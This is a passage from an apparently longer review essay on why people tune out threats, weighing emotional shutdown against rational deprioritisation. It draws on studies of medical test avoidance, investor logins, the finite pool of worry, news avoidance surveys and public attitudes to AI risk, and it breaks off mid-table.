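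In the two online experiments, the messages affected the choice of prize but not how much effort people said they would put into eating well, exercising or looking after their health. Pepper and Nettle conclude that the response is probably automatic rather than reasoned. An automatic response might still have evolved because it usually led to the same choice as deliberate calculation. Pepper and Nettle did not measure how participants felt, so it is unclear whether despair played a part. The difference between what people chose and what they said they would do is also a reason for caution about Akesson and colleagues' study, which measured only the latter.

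According to Brown and Pepper, no one else had tested the hypothesis directly in an experiment by 2024, but researchers have repeated the surveys behind it. In *The Relationship Between Perceived Uncontrollable Mortality Risk and Health Effort* (Brown and Pepper, 2024), 1,463 British adults estimated their chance of reaching the average life expectancy if they did everything they could to stay healthy and safe. Those with lower estimates put less effort into their health. The estimates accounted for 24% of the link between feeling financially secure and looking after one's health, compared with about 90% in the original, smaller American survey. A survey can't show whether low estimates lead to less effort, since people who neglect their health may comfort themselves by thinking it is beyond their control.

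Later studies have not reproduced a related result. In 2011 Griskevicius and colleagues reported that a fake newspaper article about rising violent crime changed how people felt about risks and delayed rewards, depending on how wealthy their childhood had been. *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards* (2017) reports three attempts by Pepper and colleagues to repeat this with British participants, and FORRT's atlas of replications records all three as failures. PsyPost's *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk taking* describes a later preregistered attempt that did not reproduce the result overall, although younger people from poorer backgrounds leaned slightly towards immediate rewards after thinking about death.

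These failures do not refute the fruit and chocolate experiments, which tested a different effect. But those experiments were small, used a similar method, and have no direct replication, so they are weak evidence.

Real changes in people's prospects might be more convincing than a paragraph on a screen. Brown and Pepper point to a renewal programme in north-east England, after which residents felt safer and smoked less, though better housing changes much else besides safety. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* reports an experiment in Malawi, where people are often too pessimistic about their survival. Adults aged 45 and over received information about their risk of dying, and a year later they were having less risky sex and investing more in farming, as Nettle's theory would predict. But the researchers attribute the safer sex mainly to people learning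 that those with HIV were living longer, which meant that a new partner was more likely to be infected.

### Calculation or despair

Of the three studies, Kerwin's comes closest to separating calculation from despair, because the calculation predicts that people with more exposures will be fatalistic, and they were. But someone who has had many partners and thinks each one was likely to infect her has more to despair about. Despair can also come from the calculation, when a person works out from a false figure that nothing she does will help.

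Fear can also make people less fatalistic. *Competing Narratives and Belief Cycles* (2023) reports that people's belief in precautions rises and falls with their sense of the risk. The researchers explain this with motivated beliefs, which people hold partly because they want them to be true. A frightened person may want to believe that masks work, as de Hoog and colleagues also argued, whereas someone who is only calculating may decide that masks can't help enough.

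A clearer test would vary how bad the harm is while keeping its likelihood the same, which none of these experiments did. Researchers could recruit people who already think they are almost certain to catch a disease and tell half of them that it is deadlier than they thought. If people are calculating whether precautions are worthwhile, this news should make them more careful, or at least no less careful. If it made them less careful, that calculation could not explain the change.

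Such an experiment would also need to measure attention, which these studies mostly did not. Their only evidence on whether fatalistic people avoid information is self-reported HIV testing among the villagers in Kerwin's study.

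## What people do with real medical tests, investments and public dangers

Researchers can also study attention outside experiments, using clinics' records of who takes a test, brokers' records of who logs in to an account, and counts of what people post on Twitter. These choices have real consequences. But nobody assigns people a disease or a loss at random, so the people who look and the people who look away may differ in ways unrelated to control.

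### Five diseases

*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) pooled 92 studies and six American health surveys, with 564,497 participants in 25 countries. It estimates that 30% of people avoided information about their health or were likely to, for example by refusing a test, staying away from doctors or not returning for a result. The last column of the table gives the range in which the true rate plausibly lies.

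| Disease | What doctors can do | Share avoiding information | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | Little; incurable | 41% | 2–81% |
| Huntington's | Little; incurable | 40% | 26–55% |
| HIV | Treat it and prolong life | 32% | 25–39% |
| Cancer | Treat it, often prolonging life | 29% | 23–35% |
| Diabetes | Manage it | 24% | 13–36% |

Both explanations predict this order, just as both predicted the results of the experiments in which some people were told a disease was treatable and others were told it was untreatable.

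The order is also uncertain. The Alzheimer's figure comes from three studies totaling 251 people, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Even the 16-point gap between Huntington's and diabetes could be due to chance, judging by the width of their intervals.

The diseases differ in more than how well doctors can treat them. Huntington's is inherited, so a person's result also gives information about their children's risk. HIV carries a stigma. Nine of the HIV studies took place in Africa, where people who never returned for a result may have lived far from the clinic. Five of the six diabetes studies were American experiments or survey panels, whose participants may have had little reason to think they were ill.

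Offer and colleagues also found that avoidance was more common among people who felt overloaded with information (a correlation of 0.26) and less common among those with high self-efficacy (−0.28) or trust in the medical system (−0.25). Anxious people avoided information slightly more (0.14). The link with overload fits the idea that people avoid information to save effort, and the link with anxiety fits the idea that they do it to escape fear, but neither link is strong. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation between people. Mistrust could lead to avoidance for either reason. A patient who doubts her doctors has less use for what they tell her, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* notes that people with little trust also expect less from treatment, which makes a diagnosis more frightening.

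How threatened people felt made no difference on average (a mean correlation of 0.00), although the correlation ranged from −0.42 to 0.28 across 19 studies. This doesn't rule out the emotional explanation. If a greater threat makes people with a remedy pay attention and people without one look away, a study that mixes the two groups could find no correlation.

The 30% figure combines people who avoided information with people who said they probably would. Offer and colleagues counted a stated likelihood of avoiding as one of five kinds of avoidance, and they don't report in the main text how many of the 84 estimates rest on it. The distinction matters because people often say they want a test and then don't take it. This gap can be large, as it is with testing for Huntington's disease.

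### The Huntington's test

Huntington's disease usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50, causing involuntary movements, declining mental ability and psychiatric problems. It kills people about 20 years later. Someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits it eventually falls ill. A blood test has been available since 1993 and costs $200 to $300, or perhaps twice that with the counselling most centres require.

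*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) studied 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not been tested when they enrolled. Over about ten years, 7% took the test, and only about 5% took it before noticing any signs of the disease. Other research finds that 5 to 10% of people at risk take the test in their lifetime without symptoms. So more than 90% decline it, compared with the 40% that Offer and colleagues report. That 50-point gap is about three times the gap between diabetes and Alzheimer's in the table.

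Oster and colleagues also collect figures for other genetic tests among people with a family history of a disease. About 60% took a test for breast and ovarian cancer and 40% took one for colon cancer, while 25% were interested in a test for Alzheimer's. This is a fairer comparison than the table because the tests are alike and the people are all at raised risk. Again, fewer people want to know about diseases that doctors can't treat. But the Huntington's test is also the only one that gives a certain answer. Someone who cared only about usefulness would prefer that certainty, whereas someone who relies on hope might prefer a test that leaves room for doubt.

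The study suggests that the test result could have helped the people who refused it to plan, even though nobody can prevent or cure the disease. People who knew they had the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't. They were also more likely to divorce, to make major changes to their finances and recreation, and to become pregnant or have a partner who did.

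The people who hadn't taken the test planned as if they were certain to be healthy, matching the people without the mutation on all five kinds of decision. If they had been weighing a 50% risk, they should have behaved somewhere in between the two groups who knew. Even people whose movements showed they had a greater than 90% chance of carrying the mutation planned this way, except that they may have been somewhat more likely to retire.

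These people gave the disease a great deal of time, so saving attention does not explain why they did not want the answer, either. They answered questionnaires and had a neurological examination about every nine months for up to ten years. They also let researchers analyse their DNA, on the understanding that nobody would ever tell them the result.

This is some of the best evidence for emotional shutdown, though it has weaknesses. People who take a test may be natural planners who would have reorganised their lives anyway. The pregnancy figures come from very few people, and few would have predicted that carriers would be more likely to have a child. Some people may also refuse the test for practical reasons. Many who took it paid for it themselves, although insurance would have covered it, probably to keep the result private.

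People who protect themselves from bad news should also underestimate their risk. Examiners rated some untested participants as showing unequivocal signs of the disease. On average, these participants put their chance of carrying the mutation at 52%, and 11% said they had no chance.

The 52% is weaker evidence than it appears. The examiners didn't share their ratings, so a participant who hadn't noticed anything wrong was right to say about 50%. In part of their analysis, Oster and colleagues account for this by estimating how many people notice signs at each stage, and they still find that beliefs barely respond to symptoms. The answers of the 11% are harder to justify, because anyone with an affected parent knows that the risk is not zero.

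Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, offer another explanation for the optimism. The disease can damage parts of the brain that people need to recognise their own symptoms, so a patient may be unaware of them without denial or wishful thinking. Oster and colleagues had argued that simple confusion couldn't explain the optimism, because it would not make people consistently too hopeful. But impaired awareness would, because a person who can't see her symptoms can only underestimate them. Oster and colleagues' stronger reply is that people with very mild signs, who were unlikely to be much impaired, also failed to adjust their beliefs. Damage to awareness also can't explain why people without symptoms refuse the test.

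People became more likely to take the test as signs of the disease appeared, and those whom examiners judged almost certain to have it took it most often. In another group of patients, 75% of those who noticed symptoms while still untested later took the test. Dread alone doesn't easily explain this. A test usually helps decisions most when a person is unsure, so usefulness doesn't explain the pattern well either, unless these people still thought the odds were about even. Oster and colleagues explain it with their model of chosen beliefs, in which planning for a healthy life does more harm the likelier a person is to be ill. Alternatively, people may avoid the test to protect their hope, and have less hope to protect once symptoms such as shaking hands appear.

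People who do take the test early mainly want to plan their lives and end the uncertainty, according to the 2025 study *Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions*. The test only partly ends the uncertainty, since a carrier still doesn't know when the disease will begin or how fast it will progress.

### Investors who don't look

Taking a medical test is a single decision, but an investor can decide every day whether to look at her savings. Golman and colleagues reported that investors look less when the market is down. Researchers can use the records behind that finding to test, in several ways, whether investors look less because looking is unpleasant or because it is useless.

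In *Financial Attention* (2015), Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 100,000 retirement accounts at the American investment company Vanguard through 2007 and 2008. The number of people logging in was 9.5% lower the day after the Dow Jones share index fell than the day after it rose. The typical investor logged in on 36 days in two years and traded on only one, so most visits had no immediate use.

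Usefulness alone doesn't explain why investors logged in less often after a fall than after a rise. Some investors hunt for bargains or try to limit their losses after a fall, and people who logged in then were more likely to trade. A long-term saver might reasonably decide that she has nothing to do after a fall, but she has nothing to do after a rise either, and she still logged in then.

Sicherman and colleagues also studied 66,468 accounts that had held no shares in either year. Among investors whose logins clearly depended on the market, 79% of those in the main sample checked their accounts less after a fall, compared with 33% of those without shares. The rest of those without shares checked more, perhaps because they expected to feel good about gains on their bonds or about having avoided a loss.

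But investors logged in more after a daily fall of more than about 3% than after a day with no change. Most of these falls came in late 2008, during the financial crisis, when investors could tell from the headlines that the news would be bad. They avoided ordinary bad news but looked during a disaster, which is nearly the reverse of Witte's prediction that people face a growing threat up to a critical point and then give up. They may have wondered whether to move their money, or may have found it harder not to know.

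Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014), in *The Meerkat Effect*, found a different pattern among 617 British investors between 2004 and 2009. The investors logged in more after both gains and losses, like meerkats on the lookout, even at weekends, when they couldn't trade. They differed greatly from the Vanguard savers: they managed their own shares, logged in on 37% of trading days, and had volunteered for a survey that only about 3% of invited customers completed. Some of the disagreement may come from control, since frequent traders have more use for bad news than people who leave a pension alone for decades. The pattern was also weaker among investors who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious. That fits the idea that emotion affects how closely people watch their money, though a study of 617 unusual investors can't settle the matter.

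Both studies leave open whether people were avoiding news or just an unpleasant sight. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Utility*, tried to separate the two with records from about 97,400 accounts at a British broker. In the days after buying a stock, investors were more likely to log in if its price had risen the day before than if it had fallen. The difference was about 1.5 percentage points after allowing for the market and their other shares, compared with a usual chance of about 45%. Investors can only behave like this if they already know how the stock has done, so they aren't logging in to find out.

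Investors whose newest stock had fallen bought and sold fewer of their other stocks, and all or nearly all of the difference came from their logging in less often. Avoiding the sight of one loss led them to neglect the rest of their shares.

Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues then ran three online experiments. In the first, they asked investors to name their largest holding and emailed them its performance over the past six months. The email also invited them to take a second survey about that stock for extra pay. People whose stock had gained were about 21% more likely to take part. In the second experiment, doubling the pay made less difference than whether the stock had risen or fallen. In the third, telling some people that the survey would also give them new information about their stock made little difference.

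The uselessness of the information can't explain why people turned down money to avoid a subject they already knew about. Charging people to refuse information was meant to provide this kind of evidence. But the researchers couldn't choose whose stock rose, so people with losing stocks may have been less keen on surveys in general. They also compared gains with losses, so the result could come from people enjoying their success as much as from people avoiding their failure.

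People behave similarly with their bank accounts, where more is at stake. Olafsson and Pagel (2017), in *The Ostrich in Us*, studied people's logins together with their income, spending and balances. According to the published version (2025), people check their accounts more when they have more cash. Checking drops sharply when the balance goes below zero and keeps falling as the overdraft grows. Someone near her limit has an unusually good reason to look, because she could avoid penalty charges. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues cite evidence that people in the same Icelandic data could have saved a substantial amount by checking more often. Someone with an empty account may save attention by not checking if she has no purchases to decide on, but she still has decisions to make about avoiding the charges.

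Investors may also benefit from looking away. Sicherman and colleagues point out that people who ignore their accounts in a downturn can't sell at the bottom, which small investors often do. Those who checked their accounts less after market falls also traded less in falling markets. An investor who knows that she panics might sensibly avoid the news to manage her fear.

These studies support the emotional explanation, but mostly for dangers people can do something about. An investor can still sell after a fall, and a person with an overdraft can still spend less. If people avoid information even when it would help them, fear or discomfort must be able to outweigh its usefulness. We can't tell from these studies how much of the inattention to smog or war comes from fear, because information about those dangers is less useful.

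### When one danger replaces another

People can also stop following a danger because another has taken its place. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so they worry less about one threat when they become more worried about another. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed it in the 1990s to explain why concern for the environment rises and falls. It seemed to fit the 2008 recession, when more people began to doubt that climate change was real or serious.

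The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test, because the new threat arrived suddenly and for reasons unrelated to climate change. In *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry and finite pool of attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used data from the United States, Italy and China to compare the limited-worry hypothesis with the alternative that only attention is limited. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers found the same result in a large American sample that they followed over time.

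Worry about the two threats rose together, the opposite of what would happen if people had a fixed supply of worry. People may have seen the threats as connected, but Sisco and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the pattern. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), a poster on the same research, reported that attention to terrorism also fell while worry about it did not, though few people would connect terrorism with a virus.

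Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. People rated the seriousness of climate change on four measures. Three did not change significantly, and the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. In June 2020, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% thought the reverse. For Britain's future, opinion was almost evenly split.

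Meanwhile, people talked about climate change much less. Evensen and colleagues examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months. Unless people more than doubled their tweeting about everything else, they also wrote fewer tweets about the climate.

These findings are limited because a third of the people in the first survey did not answer the second. Evensen and colleagues also asked how serious and how real people thought climate change was, not how worried they felt, and people can judge a danger serious without worrying about it. Finally, a year of school strikes and wildfires might have raised concern by as much as the pandemic lowered it, but people who had heard about those events did not change their views more than others did.

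Two researchers found that climate tweets from 2019 to 2021 became less negative and expressed less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. They took this as support for the limited-worry hypothesis. A later paper, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, describes the disagreement over whether worry or attention is limited and notes that surveys appear to favour limited attention.

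The surveys seem more reliable on this point. Tweets show what people chose to say in public, and the people who kept tweeting about the climate during the pandemic may not have been the angriest about it beforehand. Lockdowns also stopped most street protests, which had given people something to be angry about online. Someone as worried about the climate as ever may find it tactless to say so while others are dying of a virus.

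Rational deprioritisation is the likelier explanation when people pay less attention to a threat but stay just as worried about it. In the spring of 2020, people needed news of the pandemic to know whether they could go to work, visit their parents or buy food safely, while news about the climate changed little about what they would do that week. Someone who followed the most useful news would have switched to the pandemic without changing her mind about the climate. Emotional shutdown explains the switch less well, because climate change had not become more frightening or harder to influence, and people who dismiss a danger to relieve their fear would be expected to report less concern about it.

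One version of the emotional explanation is still possible. People frightened by the virus may have avoided reading about melting glaciers because they couldn't face more bad news. They could still truthfully tell a researcher that climate change worried them, because the question would bring it back to mind, so a survey of beliefs would not detect their avoidance. But if fear of the virus had made people avoid climate news, we might expect their worry about the climate to weaken at least a little, and instead it rose along with worry about COVID-19.

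None of these researchers studied whether people felt able to influence climate change, but that feeling probably changed little between the two surveys. People can therefore turn away from a danger for reasons unrelated to how powerless they feel. A Delhi resident who stops reading about smog during an epidemic or an election may worry about her lungs and trust masks as much as she did the month before.

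## Surveys of who avoids information about threats

People often worry most about dangers they have little control over. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes surveys that asked people to rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as how new each one was and whether the people exposed to it could control their risk. Hazards rated as harder to control also tended to be rated as more dreaded. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was, and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. In a related survey of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Experts, whose rankings followed yearly deaths more closely, ranked it 20th.

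The "unknown" dimension, which covers new and poorly understood hazards, was less closely related to how risky people thought a hazard was, but it affected how they reacted to accidents. According to Slovic, a train wreck can kill many people without much public alarm, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor alarms people because they take it as a sign of worse to come from a technology they don't understand.

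People don't tune out every danger they can't control or understand, since nuclear power worries many of them. But Slovic's surveys compared hazards rather than people, so they don't show who avoids information about a hazard. Nearly everyone might dread reactors more than bicycles, even if the people who feel most powerless about reactors never read about them.

His respondents were also answering a researcher's questions, so the survey itself directed their attention to the subject. Someone can call nuclear power dreadful, ask for strict regulation, and still skip every article about it. These responses can be consistent. If only the government can make reactors safer, she might want it to act but save her own attention by leaving the details to its inspectors. She might also leave the subject to the government because she finds it too complicated, as in Shepherd and Kay's experiments.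 To find out who tunes out, researchers have to ask people how closely they follow a threat as well as how much they fear it.

### What goes with avoidance

In *Disentangling the Effects of Cognitive, Affective, and Sociocultural Factors* (2024), Liu and Chen pooled 52 articles on why people avoid information about risks. Of the 11 possible influences they examined, seven were significantly related to avoidance.

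They report each relationship as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The table converts the correlations into percentages, which are easier to picture. Suppose, for example, we divide people into a more anxious half and a less anxious half. The last two columns give the percentage of each half who would avoid more information than the median person, if people's scores follow a bell curve. With no relationship, both percentages would be 50%.

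| Influence | Correlation with avoidance | Bigger avoiders among high scorers | Bigger avoiders among low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms that favour avoiding information | 0.50 | 67% | 33% |
| Information overload | 0.30 | 60% | 40% |
| Anxiety | 0.26 | 58% | 42% |
| Fatalism | 0.18 | 56% | 44% |
| Worry | −0.08 | 47% | 53% |
| Feeling that one doesn't know enough | −0.09 | 47% | 53% |
| Efficacy belief | −0.11 | 46% | 54% |

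Efficacy belief, the closest of these to perceived control, has a small correlation with avoidance. People who feel less able to deal with a danger avoid information about it slightly more, but efficacy accounts for about 1% of the variation in avoidance. Someone guessing who the bigger avoiders were from efficacy alone would be right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This is awkward for both explanations, since in each, people tune out because they see nothing they can do. But the average may understate the relationship among people who feel threatened. In Witte's model, efficacy matters only to them, because others ignore the subject anyway. A person trying to save attention would also have no use for a remedy to a danger she thinks trivial. Suppose the correlation is −0.33 among the third of people who take a danger seriously and zero among everyone else. If the two groups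 are otherwise alike, the overall correlation will be about −0.11.

Researchers can also mean different things by efficacy. A woman may be sure she could find and understand an article about radon but doubt she could afford to fix her basement. Short questionnaires measure such beliefs imprecisely, which weakens any correlation with avoidance. Most surveys also ask about a single danger people can do at least something about. They compare people who feel more capable with people who feel less capable, but avoidance may differ more between dangers that have a remedy and dangers that don't. Self-efficacy was more closely related to avoidance in Offer and colleagues' review of medical information, where a patient's own actions usually matter more than they do for smog.

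Fatalism has a somewhat larger correlation, 0.18. Surveys usually measure it as a belief, for example by asking whether people agree that everything seems to cause cancer, so it overlaps with perceived control. Someone who agrees may find news about cancer frightening, but she also has little reason to read about another risk.

As in Offer and colleagues' review, people who feel overloaded with information avoid it more, perhaps to save effort and perhaps because overload is unpleasant. People who feel they need to know more avoid information very slightly less, which would make sense if people stop reading when they think they know enough. The correlations also varied with the type of information and with how uncomfortable people in a culture tend to be with ambiguity (uncertainty avoidance).

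### Other people's silence

People's avoidance of information correlates most strongly with whether they think those around them avoid it or expect them to, which has little to do with control. In a family that never mentions the disease that killed a grandmother, a daughter may put off her own test partly because asking about it would upset everyone.

Either of the two explanations could account for the effect of norms. A group can help its members keep a frightening subject out of mind by not talking about it. But a Delhi resident who notices that none of her neighbours follow the smog problem has good reason to doubt that they will ever press the government together. This lower sense of collective efficacy makes the news less useful to her.

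The correlation of 0.50 probably overstates how much other people influence us. People who avoid a subject may assume that everyone does, or make friends with people who don't bring it up. Researchers also usually ask about norms and avoidance in similar words on the same questionnaire, so a respondent who tends to agree with such statements will agree with both. But even if norms have only half the influence the correlation suggests, they still matter more than efficacy beliefs. Someone could tune out a threat just because nobody she knows talks about it.

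### Anxiety and worry

Anxious people avoid information more (0.26), but worried people avoid it very slightly less (−0.08). This seems odd because "anxious" and "worried" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech.

Worry and anxiety may be linked differently to avoidance because researchers ask about them differently. To measure worry, they tend to ask how concerned someone is about a particular danger, so the answer partly reflects how much that person thinks is at stake. To measure anxiety, they tend to ask how the person feels, for example whether the subject makes them tense or nervous. People who think a lot is at stake have a reason to read about a danger, but those who feel tense when they read have a reason to stop. One Delhi mother may check the air quality index every morning because she worries about her son's asthma. Another may be just as concerned about her son, but her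 heart races when she sees the number, so she no longer looks.

Many people probably feel both at once, which may be why the correlation for worry is close to zero. It also fits Sisco and colleagues' finding that during the pandemic people kept worrying about climate change but gave it less attention.

If emotional shutdown explains avoidance, more anxious people should avoid information more. Someone who is only saving attention has no reason to avoid a subject more because it makes her tense, so the correlation of 0.26 between anxiety and avoidance slightly favours the emotional explanation. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that anxiety came first. A person who never opens her test results also never gets good news, and may grow more anxious as a result. Some of the difference between the results for anxiety and worry may also come from the subjects that each group of studies covered,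 since researchers don't always measure both feelings.

### Covid patients in Shanghai

Few surveys have measured fear and powerlessness separately in the same people. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did so in *Exploring the roles of fear and powerlessness*, with 557 Covid-19 patients in Shanghai's modular hospitals in April and May 2022. The patients rated how much they agreed with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. One statement about powerlessness was that they had felt they could do nothing after they were infected. The statements about avoidance were that they had wanted no more information about the virus and that they had deliberately ignored some.

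Most patients were not avoiding information, and the average avoidance score was 2.3, below the neutral midpoint of 3. Patients who felt more powerless avoided information more (a correlation of 0.26), and so did patients who thought the virus was riskier (0.28). But patients who were more afraid did not avoid information noticeably more (0.05).

Zhang and colleagues then tested a model in which thinking the virus was risky made patients afraid, fear made them feel powerless, and powerlessness made them avoid information. That chain is statistically significant but accounts for only about 3% of the link between perceived risk and avoidance. About a sixth of the link runs through powerlessness alone, and more than four-fifths runs directly from risk to avoidance without involving either feeling.

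Patients who felt they could do nothing avoided information whether or not they were frightened. This fits rational deprioritisation, but it could also reflect distress, because powerlessness can itself be upsetting and two questions about it can't show whether a patient was despairing or realistic. Witte also expects people to avoid information only when they are frightened and see no remedy. The researchers did not test this, because their model did not allow the effect of fear to be greater among patients who felt powerless.

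The link between perceived risk and avoidance may also have come from the questionnaire. Two of the six statements used to measure perceived risk were that the patient did not know what had caused Covid-19 and that she was unclear about the government's measures to control it. Someone who avoids information about the virus is likely to agree with both, so the link may partly mean that people who avoid information are uninformed.

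The same problem affects the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues measured everything at one time and acknowledge that their data can't establish cause. Feeling powerless might make a patient ignore the news, or ignoring the news might make her feel powerless because she doesn't know what she could do. A high fever might cause all of it by making a patient feel in danger and unable to look after herself, and leaving her too tired to read.

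A good statistical fit can't help to choose between these accounts, because the model connects each of the four measures to every other. It would fit the patients' answers exactly as well with every arrow reversed, running from avoidance to powerlessness to fear to perceived risk. To learn which came first, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly or change how powerless some of them felt.

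### Switching off the news

The largest regular survey of avoidance concerns news in general. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, publishes it yearly as the *Digital News Report*, which covers 48 countries and territories. In 2026, 42% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017 (Reuters Institute, *Our podcast*, 2026). The overall figure was nearly the same in 2025, at 40%, but avoidance has since risen significantly in Denmark and Norway.

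*Ten talking points from the Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2025* (2025) lists the most common reasons people gave for avoiding news as its effect on their mood (39%) and feeling overwhelmed by it (31%), followed by too much coverage of conflict. Fewer people cited powerlessness or difficulty understanding the news. However, Nic Newman, who led the report at the time, said in 2024 that people who avoid some of the news often feel powerless over enormous events.

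These answers are more compatible than they seem. Someone who feels miserable after reading about a war she can't stop might tick the box about her mood, although the news upsets her because she is powerless. A survey that lists mood and powerlessness as separate answers would not show that connection, but interviewers can ask her to explain her answer.

The most common reason people give is emotional, and the next most common is having too much to attend to. Both answers are probably incomplete, because people don't always know why they stopped following the news, and it is more flattering to say that the news is depressing than to say that they prefer entertainment.

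Organisations and researchers who write about these figures mostly explain avoidance as an emotional response. The European Federation of Journalists argues that it is often a form of "emotional self-defense" rather than apathy, and points to Bulgaria and Greece, where 63% and 60% avoid the news. *Too much news* (Moe and Ytre-Arne, 2026) describes "saturation", a tipping point at which news no longer seems valuable and people need a break from it. Moe and Ytre-Arne don't think people in this state have stopped caring. But saturation combines emotional strain with a fall in usefulness, and a person who needs a break from distressing headlines is in a different position from one who finds that more headlines add nothing new.

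Distrust may also lead people to avoid the news. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings 2025 Digital News Report* (2025) found that only 22% of Greeks trusted the news, compared with 67% of Finns, and that 58% of people worldwide worried about telling real news from fake online. By 2026, overall trust had fallen from 40% to 37%, the lowest since the institute began measuring it. People have less use for news they don't believe, as with Delhi's air-quality readings, so some Greeks may avoid the news because they distrust it rather than because it frightens or overwhelms them.

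Other changes in people's news habits are not about threats. The share who say they are interested in news has fallen by about 15 percentage points in five years, to less than half. Jim Egan, the report's lead author in 2026, attributes this partly to competition from everything else on people's phones. The share of "casual users", who have little interest in news and rarely follow it, has grown from 16% to about a quarter. Many of them may never have followed the news closely enough to tune out.

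The survey therefore doesn't show how many people avoid news of dangers they feel powerless to influence. A person who says she sometimes avoids the news might be skipping coverage of Gaza, football or a particular politician. She might also still know a good deal, because she may read the news on many other days. Mitali Mukherjee, the institute's director, describes avoidance as being as much an attitude as a behaviour. Some of the rise since 2017 could reflect more people thinking of themselves as news avoiders, without much change in what they read.

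### Worried about AI, and watching

Artificial intelligence should be a good subject for studying powerlessness, since few people can influence how companies develop it and many find it hard to understand. In surveys the Pew Research Center published in 2025, more than half of American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and more than half wanted more control.

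The Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. Of those surveyed, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, 17% expected a positive one, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among people who expected a very negative effect, 83% said this about regulation, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. Slovic's respondents also tended to want strict regulation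 of technologies they dreaded.

Most of these people have not tuned AI out completely, since 78% said they had heard at least a moderate amount about it. People can evidently feel powerless and concerned about AI and still hear a fair amount about it. But they can hear about it in the news and at work without trying to, and the survey didn't ask whether they looked for more information or tried to avoid it.

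The Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated the main questions in June and July and reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share expecting a negative effect was 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little was 68%. Neither share had changed by enough to rule out chance. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%.

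A data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that ordinary people can hope to stop, by going to a planning meeting or lobbying a councillor. People may therefore have become more engaged with AI where they had some control over it. But data centres also raise worries about electricity bills and water, and neither survey asked whether people thought they could stop one.

In the summer survey, people who had not used AI in the past month were the most pessimistic about it and had heard the least about it. Of these non-users, 54% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of people who had used it many times or almost daily. Likewise, 47% of non-users had heard little or nothing about AI, compared with 9% of the frequent users. Some non-users may have been frightened enough to avoid both the technology and the news about it. Others may have had no occasion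 to use AI, and little interest in reading about a product they disliked. Researchers could begin to separate these groups by asking non-users how they felt when AI came up in the news and whether they changed the channel.

### The message that came last

People can be concerned about AI and still rank it low among their problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents thought AI was less important than problems such as war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Other polls from the period found that around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after prominent scientists and company leaders warned of it.

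Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity). Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each.

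Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. People push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The first reason is close to emotional shutdown. But the researchers took all three from earlier research on other subjects, and the message test did not measure any of them.

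The test also gave participants no chance to tune out, because they had to choose among the four messages on the screen. It therefore shows which messages they found persuasive after reading them, but not which ones they would have scrolled past at home. The scores are also relative, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people want to sign a petition.

Someone could have rejected the extinction messages for several reasons, and each implies something different about her other beliefs.

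| Why she might pick an extinction message as least compelling | What else we would expect of her |
|---|---|
| Emotional shutdown | She thinks extinction is a real possibility, feels frightened and sees no remedy |
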